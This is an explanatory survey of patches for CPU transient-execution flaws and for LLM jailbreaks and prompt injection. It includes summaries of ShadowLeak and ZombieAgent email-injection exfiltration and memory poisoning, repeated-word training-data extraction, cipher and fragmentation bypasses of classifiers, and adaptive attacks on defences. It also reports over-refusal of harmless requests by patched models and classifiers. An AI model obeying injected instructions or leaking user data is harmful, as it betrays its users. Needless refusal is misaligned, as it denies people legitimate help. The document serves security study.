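*Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022) studied how the slowdown caused by the protections changed over processor generations. Behrens's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (2022), gives the details. The researchers tested five Intel and three AMD designs dating from 2014 to 2021. They ran Linux with its default protections, then switched them off one after another. Runs with identical settings differed by a couple of percent, so they repeated each test until the margin of error was small.

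| Workload | Slowdown from the protections |
|---|---|
| LEBench, which calls the kernel constantly | Over 30% on older Intel chips, under 3% on the newest |
| Octane 2, JavaScript in Firefox | 15% to 25%, with little change between generations |
| LEBench inside a virtual machine, host protections only | Within 3% either way |
| Disk access from a virtual machine | Median under 2% |
| PARSEC, computation inside one program | Usually within 0.5% either way, never over 2% |

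Most protections do extra work when the processor crosses a security boundary, which explains much of the variation. LEBench made millions of system calls per second, the disk test left the virtual machine only tens of thousands of times per second, and PARSEC hardly crossed a boundary.

The kernel workload got faster because newer chips no longer needed the high-overhead fixes for Meltdown and the other repaired flaws. JavaScript did not get faster, because even the newest chips still had the flaws its protections address. About half of its slowdown came from protections against the original bounds-check attack, which the JavaScript engine builds into the code it generates. An instance fix thus keeps slowing users' programs until somebody repairs the hardware, and nobody had done that for bounds checks.

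Behrens was cautiously optimistic, because the fixes that still slowed new chips substantially were all for attacks from the first months of 2018. Later attacks had been quick to repair in hardware or could be fixed in software with little slowdown. Retbleed followed in July 2022, and its patches again caused large slowdowns. The study's kernels, version 5.14 at the latest, also lacked the fixes for Downfall, Inception and Training Solo, so the 3% figure describes early 2022. Administrators can measure the effect on their own machines by starting Linux with `mitigations=off` and comparing performance with the default settings. Phoronix's *Intel CPU Security Mitigation Costs From Haswell Through Panther Lake* (2026) makes this comparison on laptops with Intel chips spanning more than a decade.

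A broader defence need not be slower than a collection of narrow ones. Behrens also built Ward, a research kernel that handles many system calls with only the calling process's data in its address map. Because other processes' secrets are out of reach, Ward can skip many slow fixes, and it removed up to half of their overhead on older processors. Ward assumes that memory absent from the current and previous page tables cannot affect the processor's internal state. Linux developers have considered a related design, address space isolation (ASI). In *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2022), its advocates argued that a complete defence would otherwise require very frequent flushing and halting of sibling cores, a slowdown they called unacceptable in realistic scenarios.

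### Protections that are off by default

The low figures in the table are partly the result of leaving out two costly protections.

SSBD, the control against stale reads, applies by default only to programs that request it. Behrens attributes this to the difficulty of the attack and the large slowdown SSBD causes. Linux used to switch SSBD on for every program that installed system-call filters, including Firefox, so SSBD contributed to the JavaScript figures above. Linux 5.16 ended that in January 2022, and Firefox releases at the time did not turn SSBD back on. Programs still had to opt in as of August 2025, according to an entry by David Kaplan of AMD in Linux's *History log* (2025).

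Hyperthreading also stays on, even on chips with the MDS flaws. The researchers who found those flaws had recommended turning it off, but Linux developers considered the risk acceptable given how much performance users would lose.

### Attack vector controls

An administrator who wanted to drop unnecessary protections used to need to know each flaw by name, with options such as `retbleed=off`. In July 2025 Kaplan documented a simpler method, attack vector controls, which group protections by who might attack whom. Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* lists five groups:

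| Group | Attacker and target | Default |
|---|---|---|
| User-to-kernel | A program attacks the kernel | On |
| User-to-user | A program attacks another program | On |
| Guest-to-host | A virtual machine attacks its host | On if the kernel can host virtual machines |
| Guest-to-guest | A virtual machine attacks another | On if the kernel can host virtual machines |
| Cross-thread | A program or virtual machine attacks whatever shares its core | Partly on, with hyperthreading left running |

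Suppose a cloud company's customers control virtual machines but cannot run programs directly on the host. The company could start the host with `mitigations=auto,no_user_kernel,no_user_user`. Linux would then turn off page-table isolation, which only stops programs from reading kernel memory. It would still clear buffers to protect against MDS, because a malicious virtual machine could also exploit that flaw.

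Kaplan (2025), in *Documentation/x86*, explains why attacks on the kernel and attacks between programs have separate switches. Kernel developers control what code runs in the kernel, so new protections there may change the risk. They typically don't control the code in other people's programs. But the kernel's address map covers all physical memory, so a program that can read the kernel can also read other programs. Protecting programs from each other therefore requires both switches.

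Kernel developers add newly discovered flaws to the groups, so an administrator's choice also applies to future fixes. Grouping doesn't change the fixes. Each group draws from a list of 18 named vulnerabilities, and an unknown variant isn't covered until somebody finds it and writes a mitigation. There is also no fix to enable when a vendor sees no need for one, as when Intel added no guidance after TONTOU.

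The kernel developers suggest that owners of single-user machines consider turning off user-to-kernel protection, because attackers have generally not been shown to exploit these flaws from inside a browser's sandbox. This is riskier than it sounds, because a browser runs strangers' code all day and the owner would be relying heavily on its defences. VUSec ran RIDL in Firefox's JavaScript engine, though outside the full browser.

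### Cloudflare Workers

Cloudflare tried to avoid dealing with Spectre variants one by one. Its Workers service runs customers' JavaScript on servers close to their users. A separate process for each customer would be slow to start, so thousands of customers share a process, separated only by the V8 engine. Browser makers had abandoned that arrangement because of Spectre. Cloudflare kept it, but froze the clock while a script computes and banned threads and shared memory, which scripts could use to build their own clock. Cloudflare's *security model* described the result as "resistant to the entire range of Spectre-style attacks".

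Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation Against Spectre in the Cloud*, still leaked 2 bits per minute by getting the time from a remote server. They proposed Dynamic Process Isolation (DyPrIs), which monitors the processor's event counters and moves each suspicious script into its own process. It wrongly flagged 0.61% of scripts, and Cloudflare adopted it.

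In August 2026 Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, showed that the version in production was insufficient. Schwarzl now worked at Cloudflare, and the team attacked only scripts it owned:

1. The attacker's script sends a request to the victim's script, which in most cases makes the scheduler start the victim in the same process.
2. The attacker's script opens a lasting connection to a timer server and has it note the time.
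3. A gadget based on speculative type confusion reads one secret bit and leaves a trace of it in the cache.
4. The script repeats a pattern of memory accesses that turns this one trace into a long series of fast or slow reads. A difference of a few nanoseconds grows to about a millisecond, enough for a remote clock to detect.
5. The timer server notes the time again, and the difference shows whether the bit was 0 or 1.

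The attack leaked up to 12 bits per second with about 99% accuracy, 360 times the earlier rate. Leaking a 200-character login token would take a little over two minutes, compared with more than 13 hours before. The researchers tested under favorable conditions, at night on a server that was 10% to 25% busy. Schwarzl and Pedersen point out in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that attackers could do much the same by picking a part of the world where traffic is low.

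DyPrIs missed the attack for two reasons. It isolated a script only after the script's run had ended, and regular messages over the connection could keep one run going for more than 20 hours. It also flagged scripts only if they had a high ratio of branch mispredictions to instruction-address lookups. If the threshold were 5%, a script with 600 mispredictions and 10,000 lookups would be flagged at 6%. If traffic to the timer server raised the lookups to 30,000, the ratio would fall to 2%, although the script would be leaking just as much.

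DyPrIs was an incomplete fix because it failed against the kind of attack it was built to catch. Schwarzl and Pedersen call the problem an implementation limitation, while the paper calls both flaws, the ratio and the late isolation, fundamental to the detection approach. The paper is more convincing about the ratio, because attackers can always generate more traffic. The late isolation looks repairable, and Cloudflare has since changed DyPrIs to treat long-running scripts as a separate security case.

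Cloudflare also added two protections that work without detecting the attacker. The V8 Sandbox removes the full 64-bit pointers that this gadget used, though other gadgets may still work. Since September 2025, memory protection keys have also restricted access to each customer's section of memory in hardware. Thousands of customers share about 12 keys, so if keys were assigned at random, an attacker would have the wrong key for about 92% of targets. Cloudflare instead rotates the keys so that no two sections within 32 gigabytes of each other share one. Canella and colleagues had bypassed such keys on Intel server chips, but Cloudflare's servers use AMD processors, so that result does not carry over directly.

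The company found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years, but this is mildly reassuring at best, because the system it had built to detect such attacks failed to detect this one.

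## Case reports on patched jailbreaks

When someone reports a jailbreak, the model's developer can block that attack or try to remove whatever made it work. Developers face the same choice with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A hosted model is easier to patch than a processor, because the developer can change it on its own servers. But the cause of a jailbreak is harder to find, because engineers designed every branch predictor, while researchers have only hypotheses about why a model refuses one request and answers another.

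### Kinds of patch

Developers have five main options and often combine them.

| Patch | What changes | What else it can stop | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked text | A rule rejects inputs or outputs that contain a known pattern | The same pattern on any topic | The same request in another form |
| Filter model, or classifier | A second model judges inputs, outputs or both | Variations that resemble its training examples | Disguises it cannot read, and harm spread over innocent-looking pieces |
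| System prompt | The developer adds to the standing instructions the model gets before each conversation | Any request the model recognises as covered | Inputs that get the model to give those instructions less weight |
| Further training | The model learns to refuse the reported attack and similar ones | Related attacks, sometimes on other topics | Kinds of input absent from the new training |
| Restricted action | The system may no longer take a step the attack needs, such as opening certain web addresses | Every prompt that depends on that step | Other steps with the same effect |

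Only further training changes the model itself. The other four work around it, much as operating systems worked around flawed processors.

The parts of a defence also have to work together. When CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, tested one jailbreak on ChatGPT, the service removed the prompt for violating its policies, then answered it anyway.

A broad filter also blocks harmless requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models to catch harmful requests more reliably. It later relaxed the biology classifier, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*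 reports that this classifier now blocks far fewer benign requests. Like the slowdown from processor fixes, refusals of harmless requests create pressure to keep a fix narrow.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed the leading account of why jailbreaks work. It consists of two hypotheses.

- **Competing objectives.** Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would go against the first two.
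- **Mismatched generalisation.** A model learns from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers much less. It can therefore process some kinds of input that it has never learned to refuse.

The researchers tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. To test competing objectives, they added rules about the answer's form that left little room for a refusal. GPT-4 then complied with 25% of the requests. When they reversed the rules, it complied with none, so the content of the rules mattered, not just the extra text.

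Wei and colleagues tested mismatched generalisation by sending the requests in an encoded form. GPT-4 complied with 34%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input. GPT-4's greater ability let it follow encoded requests that its safety training did not cover. They concluded that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem. They also argued that a filter needs to be about as capable as the model it guards, since it cannot block an encoded request that it cannot read.

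"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" traces the competing objectives to the training method behind GPT-4. That method rewards approved answers but also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so some conflict between the objectives remains even if training goes perfectly. The evidence is indirect, as the paper acknowledges, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish full details of how they train their models.

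Later work supports the account but doesn't settle it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model's defences stopped individually, and the combinations succeeded. Similarly, Wei and colleagues had found that their best combination worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4, while three of its ingredients worked on only 22% to 34% when used alone. However, a combined attack can also put a model's goals in conflict, so these results don't cleanly separate the two causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the account by examining which areas of language each stage of training covered, but still describes the reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood.

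CERT/CC described two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek, among others, and called this a systemic weakness. The overlap is evidence that the cause is not one company's mistake.

Prompt injection needs a further explanation because the model may be doing something it would normally do for its user. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in The Record, attributes the problem to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data. The centre advises against treating prompt injection as a form of code injection, an older software flaw, and prefers the term "confused deputy", which describes a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The traditional remedies for that problem do not work for language models, so the centre expects some risk to remain.

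### Role play and repeated words

In an early test of a patch, Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The most successful role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing site worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude. The paper's text gives a 0% success rate on Claude for all such attacks, but its results list one at 9%. The patch was broad enough that Claude refused even a harmless request with the same role-play framing.

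Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked on Claude. Restricting the style of the answer worked for 25% of requests, and encoding the request worked for 38%. If the two hypotheses are right, style restrictions sidestepped the patch by exploiting the same conflict of goals as role play, while encoded requests exploited a gap in the coverage of safety training, which is better described as a sibling flaw.

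A clearer sequence of patch and bypass began in 2023, with an attack that made ChatGPT output memorised training text. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that repeating a word many times could make the model depart from its trained chat behaviour. They recovered several megabytes of training data for about $200. In their strongest test, more than 5% of the output was long passages copied verbatim from the training data.

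The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published it on 28 November. They predicted that a filter for repeated words would be easy to build but would be "just a patch to the exploit", because the model would still have memorised the data and could still depart from its training. Their distinction between an exploit and a vulnerability closely matches the one between an instance fix and a class fix.

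OpenAI introduced such a filter around the time of publication. It looked for repeats of a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model reads as one unit. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood, two security engineers at Dropbox, found that repeats of longer sequences still worked. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 reproduced parts of a software manual almost word for word, and GPT-4 a passage from the Book of Genesis. They sent their findings to OpenAI on 24 January, and by 29 January the filter blocked the longer repeats too.

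The filter stopped the published attack, but the Dropbox engineers sidestepped it with a similar attack that reached the same memorised data. OpenAI's second filter blocked more variants, but it was still a fix for particular attacks because it did not remove the data from the model.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

The best-documented sequence from 2025 concerns prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on users who had connected ChatGPT to a Gmail account and let it browse the web. An attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked for a summary of the inbox, ChatGPT followed those instructions and sent private details to the attacker's server in a web address. The user did not have to click anything. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer had no record of it.

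According to Radware's announcement (CIO Influence, 2025), OpenAI received the report on 18 June 2025 and gave notice of a fix on 3 September. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could open them only exactly as received.

On 26 September, 23 days after that notice, Radware reported a new attack, ZombieAgent, that extracted the data without altering any address. It also bypassed a rule meant to keep ChatGPT's long-term memory separate from connected accounts, because the rule covered only one order of using the two. An attacker could plant an instruction in the memory that would keep leaking data in later conversations. According to the timeline in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd confirmed the attack on 30 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after Radware reported it.

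ZombieAgent got around the ShadowLeak fix. ChatGPT followed the new rule about addresses throughout the attack, but it still followed instructions in a stranger's email. Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026), a shorter advisory with the same name, describes vendors' protections as largely "rule-based and reactive". Radware sells protection for AI agents and reported both attacks, which is reason for some caution about its general verdict. However, Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes several other ways to steal private data from ChatGPT users, one of which bypassed a safety feature built to prevent such attacks.

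### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists weaknesses in the company's own defences, which developers rarely do. Anthropic let two government bodies that test models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks.

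The testers found that false annotations, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the text, could completely bypass early versions of the filters. Those versions were incomplete fixes, because they failed against the kind of attack they were built to catch. Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also hid requests with ciphers, and Anthropic improved the filters to recognise disguised content whatever the encoding. Other attacks split harmful text into parts that looked harmless. These would count as sidesteps if they came after the work on ciphers, but Anthropic does not date the individual findings.

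The clearest example of a developer attempting a class fix came after the testers built a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different requests. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with "the underlying vulnerability class" instead of blocking that one attack.

It is hard to tell how well the attempt worked. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that 1,700 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences by January 2026, though narrower ones still turned up. In February AISI introduced an automated method that improves an attack using only the model's responses. AISI then took hours to jailbreak Fable 5 in single exchanges, and days to extend the attack to longer tasks. CNAS doesn't connect this attack to the class that Anthropic had tried to block, so calling it a sidestep would be a guess.

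Fable 5 also received a very public patch. Within days of its release in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, apparently to get information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic (2026) later argued that the technique had only unlocked routine defensive work that other models could also do, but it still trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier succeeds against the technique over 99% of the time.

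None of the three labels applies to this patch unless a later attack gets past it. The remaining 1% may matter, depending on what happens when an attacker tries again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But repeating the same prompt probably gives the same result most of the time, and a developer can suspend the account of anyone who keeps trying.

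### Patches that held, and why few people hear of them

Some patches have held up in reported tests. The role-play training in Claude v1.3 stopped nearly all the role-play attacks that Wei and colleagues tried. Breitenbach and Wood, who followed the repetition attack until March 2024, report no way past OpenAI's second filter. Each patch held only against the attack it was made for.

There are probably many more such patches, but as with processor fixes, the ones that hold rarely lead to a report. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose developers make 1,000 patches and attackers get past 100 of them. If researchers publish half of those bypasses but only 1% of the patches that hold, the public record contains 50 failures and nine successes. A reader would conclude that about 85% of patches fail, when the true figure in this example is 10%.

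Other biases work in the opposite direction. Many reports go through private channels, such as the programme Anthropic runs for Fable 5 on the bug-bounty site HackerOne, and may never become public. Developers also influence when reports are published. OpenAI asked Dropbox to wait 90 days, then allowed it to publish after 55. On Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity, a technique scores lower if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense for measuring immediate danger, but it means a serious weakness that few people know about can get a modest score.

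Public claims of jailbreaks can also be wrong, or can use a different definition of success. In June 2026 a researcher posted what he called a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model to continue after it had refused, and did not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. By that account, the method could count as a bypass of the model's training but not of the whole system.

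### The comparison with Spectre

Published comparisons with Spectre are hard to find. Ulaa's *Why prompt injection won't go away*, a company blog post, argues that engineers learned from Spectre that "you don't fix architectural vulnerabilities" but build around them. Its first example, kernel page tables, is a poor choice because that fix was for Meltdown, which chip makers later repaired in hardware. Researchers do not seem to have developed the comparison in detail, so it has to rest on the cases themselves.

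ShadowLeak is the closest match to Spectre. As in a Spectre-type attack, the attacker steered a program that was allowed to read the secret. The secret was the user's mail, and a web address served as the side channel. OpenAI restricted that channel, and Radware found another way to get the data out, just as Canella and colleagues got data past a barrier by reading it from a different part of the processor. Radware advises companies to give assistants separate permissions for reading and for acting. This would be a broader fix, because an assistant that was only reading the inbox could not open any web address. It would also make the assistant less useful.

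An exact rule governs which program may read which address on a processor, so engineers can at least state what a complete fix would enforce. Jailbreaks fit the comparison less well because no such rule separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic notes that breaking into a computer system may be a crime or a security professional's ordinary work, depending on who is doing it and with what authorisation. A filter that has only the text of the request often cannot distinguish the two.

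## Experiments and theory on jailbreak defences

In experiments on jailbreak defences, researchers count both failed and successful attacks, whereas case reports rarely include the failures. But the experimental results depend heavily on which attacks the researchers try.

### What different tests measure

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the harmful answer or action. Suppose a developer collects 100 known jailbreak prompts and builds a filter that rejects those exact texts. The success rate on those prompts falls to 0%, but changing a few words in any of them would get it past the filter. Testing on an unchanging set of prompts therefore can't distinguish a defence that stops single attacks from one that stops a whole class of them, especially if the developer used the same prompts to build the defence.

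Researchers can make the test harder by holding back whole families of attacks until the test. A defence that stops these attacks works beyond the examples it was built on. But the people who designed them were usually not trying to beat that particular defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps adjusting the attack until it gets through. Breitenbach and Wood did this to OpenAI's filter for repeated words, and Trujillo and Yan did it to Safe RET.

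### Training on a few examples of a new attack

In 2024 the best published defences tended to fail within hours of release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore asked in *Rapid Response* how well a developer could block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing it once.

The researchers used six known attack strategies. From a successful example of each, a language model generated 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers trained a filter model on these imitations and harmless queries, then tested it on new attacks of the same kinds and on variants of the strategies that were not used in training. For example, one strategy hid requests in a cipher, and its variant used a different cipher.

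The filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the familiar strategies and by 93.6% on the variants, averaged over GPT-4o and two smaller models. Adding all the imitations lowered the average success rate over both kinds of test from 12% to about 1.3%. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly.

The researchers also tried rules that reject certain text patterns. These achieved more than a 15-fold reduction on the familiar strategies but lost much more of their effect on the variants, as one would expect of a fix aimed at specific attacks.

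The trained filter clearly stopped more than the prompts it was built on. But it had seen an example of each of the six strategies, so the experiment does not show how it would do against a seventh. The variants were also fixed in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might find ways to exploit it, and that it may be inadequate where a single answer could do great harm. The method also requires somebody to notice the new attack and the developer to act quickly.

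### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's researchers built their filters around the harm they wanted to prevent. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers added variants by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, then trained two filters on the result. One filter reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the protected model writes it and can cut it off partway.

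The first test used a prototype that guarded against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, with up to $15,000 on offer for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The participants knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had counted, so this was an adaptive test. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions, though nine described jailbreaks that got answers to more than six.

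The result was impressive, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too restrictive to sell. The test also revealed a fault outside the filters. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers found that a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter flagged an answer.

An improved version focused on chemical weapons was far more practical, raising refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. The filters therefore generalised to unfamiliar attacks, but the paper reports only automated tests of this version, in which the attacks did not adapt to the filters.

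In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model. According to a web summary also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people took part and the system held for five days. Four participants then got through all eight levels, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

#### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways past the earlier filters. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to answer in disguised terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. Both methods sidestepped the filters, because each filter did its own job but neither checked the question and answer together.

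Two of the attacks cut the model's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%, so an attacker who got through would often get a worse answer. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that somebody could find an attack that reduced accuracy less.

Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the question. This is a broader fix than adding each new disguise to the training data, because it removes the weakness that the disguises relied on. It also needed 50% more compute than the old pair of filters, so the researchers put a lighter filter in front that passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. In the final version, this first filter is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity. It adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

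The table counts high-risk findings, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight test questions in sufficient detail.

| System | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
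| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production version looks nearly four times as strong as the first system, but the counts are small. If the 14 findings had fallen at random across the two systems' 893,000 attempts, the production version would still have had one or none about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had eight findings in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a result that good less than 5% of the time. Reading the whole exchange therefore probably helps, but there are too few findings to rank the three newer systems. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounty between some of the tests.

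Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, and none found a universal jailbreak. Bounty hunters who attacked the two-stage version found none either. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools. A long test without a universal jailbreak may only mean that the best attackers did not take part.

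### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and Carlini, who had worked on the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, later joined researchers from several AI companies and universities to retest other people's defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

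The retest used three automated attack methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. One automated method followed the model's internal gradients, another trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding its successes, and the third repeatedly altered the most promising attempts. For each defence, the researchers picked the automated method that seemed most likely to work.

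| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that stress the user's task or warn against harm | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
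| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON, every test of Data Sentinel |

The fixed tests had been badly misleading. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard collection, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. The attacks that beat the first two were the same kinds that worked on undefended models.

Automated attacks on MELON give a rough measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same action both times, hidden instructions probably caused it. The attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this check and 95% of the time with a full description.

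These results seem to contradict those of Peng and colleagues, whose trained filter stopped most new variants, but the attackers were different. Training on examples can protect against similar attacks, while an adaptive attacker looks for attacks unlike those examples.

The retest has limits. The researchers assumed that attackers have ample computing power and fed each filter's confidence score back to the attack, which a commercial service might not reveal. They asked whether a defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. Most of the filters they tested were small models. As Wei and colleagues argued, a filter needs to understand whatever the guarded model understands, so larger filters such as Anthropic's might do better.

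On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives automated attacks may therefore still be unsafe. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose jailbreak fails can usually try again. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for branch history injection.

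| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a filter blocks 95% of attempts, an attacker needs only 14 independent tries for a better than even chance of getting through. If the filter lets through a tenth as many, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries, which is easy for a program but laborious for a person.

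In Anthropic's tests, the production version had one high-risk finding in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, an attacker would need about 137,000 attempts, or roughly 1,200 hours at the testers' pace, for an even chance of another. Because this estimate is based on a single finding, it could easily be several times too high or too low.

The formula fails when attempts are not independent, and the error can go either way. Suppose 1% of an attacker's prompts always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times then has a 1% chance of success, while the formula gives 63%. Differences between attackers have a similar effect. If one attacker in ten succeeds on 10% of attempts and the others never succeed, the average success rate is again 1%, but a randomly chosen attacker has only about a 10% chance of success after 100 attempts.

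Attackers who learn from each refusal succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p rises as they go. Developers can counter this by suspending accounts after a few flagged attempts or by retraining the filter while the attempts continue. They can do neither for a model that people download and run on their own machines.

Some harmful projects also require an attacker to succeed many times. Sharma and colleagues model such a project as a series of steps, each with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer. They base that figure on their most successful participant, who got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If the steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at all ten steps in a ten-step project is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A second independent try at each step would raise it to about 17%. Retries might help much less in practice, since that participant could resubmit and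 still failed on four questions. The researchers call their model illustrative, and its result depends heavily on the steps being independent. Their data give reason to doubt this, because some questions were much harder to unlock than others.

### How much work experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute avoids some of these problems by measuring how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours, and that the institute found a way past every system it tested.

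The improvement is narrow. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team, which simulates attacks, said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for certain biological requests but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributed the gains to developers' effort and investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' prediction that scale alone would not solve the problem.

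More recent figures are similar. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the AISI team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The first jailbreaks of Fable 5 also took the team hours.

The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak is a more useful measure of a defence than a success rate on a fixed test set, because experts adapt. But only the first discovery takes that long. Once somebody shares a universal jailbreak, other people can use it within minutes, until the developer notices and blocks it. The measure also depends on the experts' tools, which now include the automated method that the AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026.

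Some companies' models are now much harder to jailbreak than others. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. Fable 5's result applies only to that test, since AISI did get past its defences.

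### A proof that training alone is not enough

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) proves that if training makes a behaviour rarer but doesn't remove it, some prompt can still bring it out. The proof treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Each sentence in a prompt that fits the bad source better than the good one makes the model more likely to continue in the same way.

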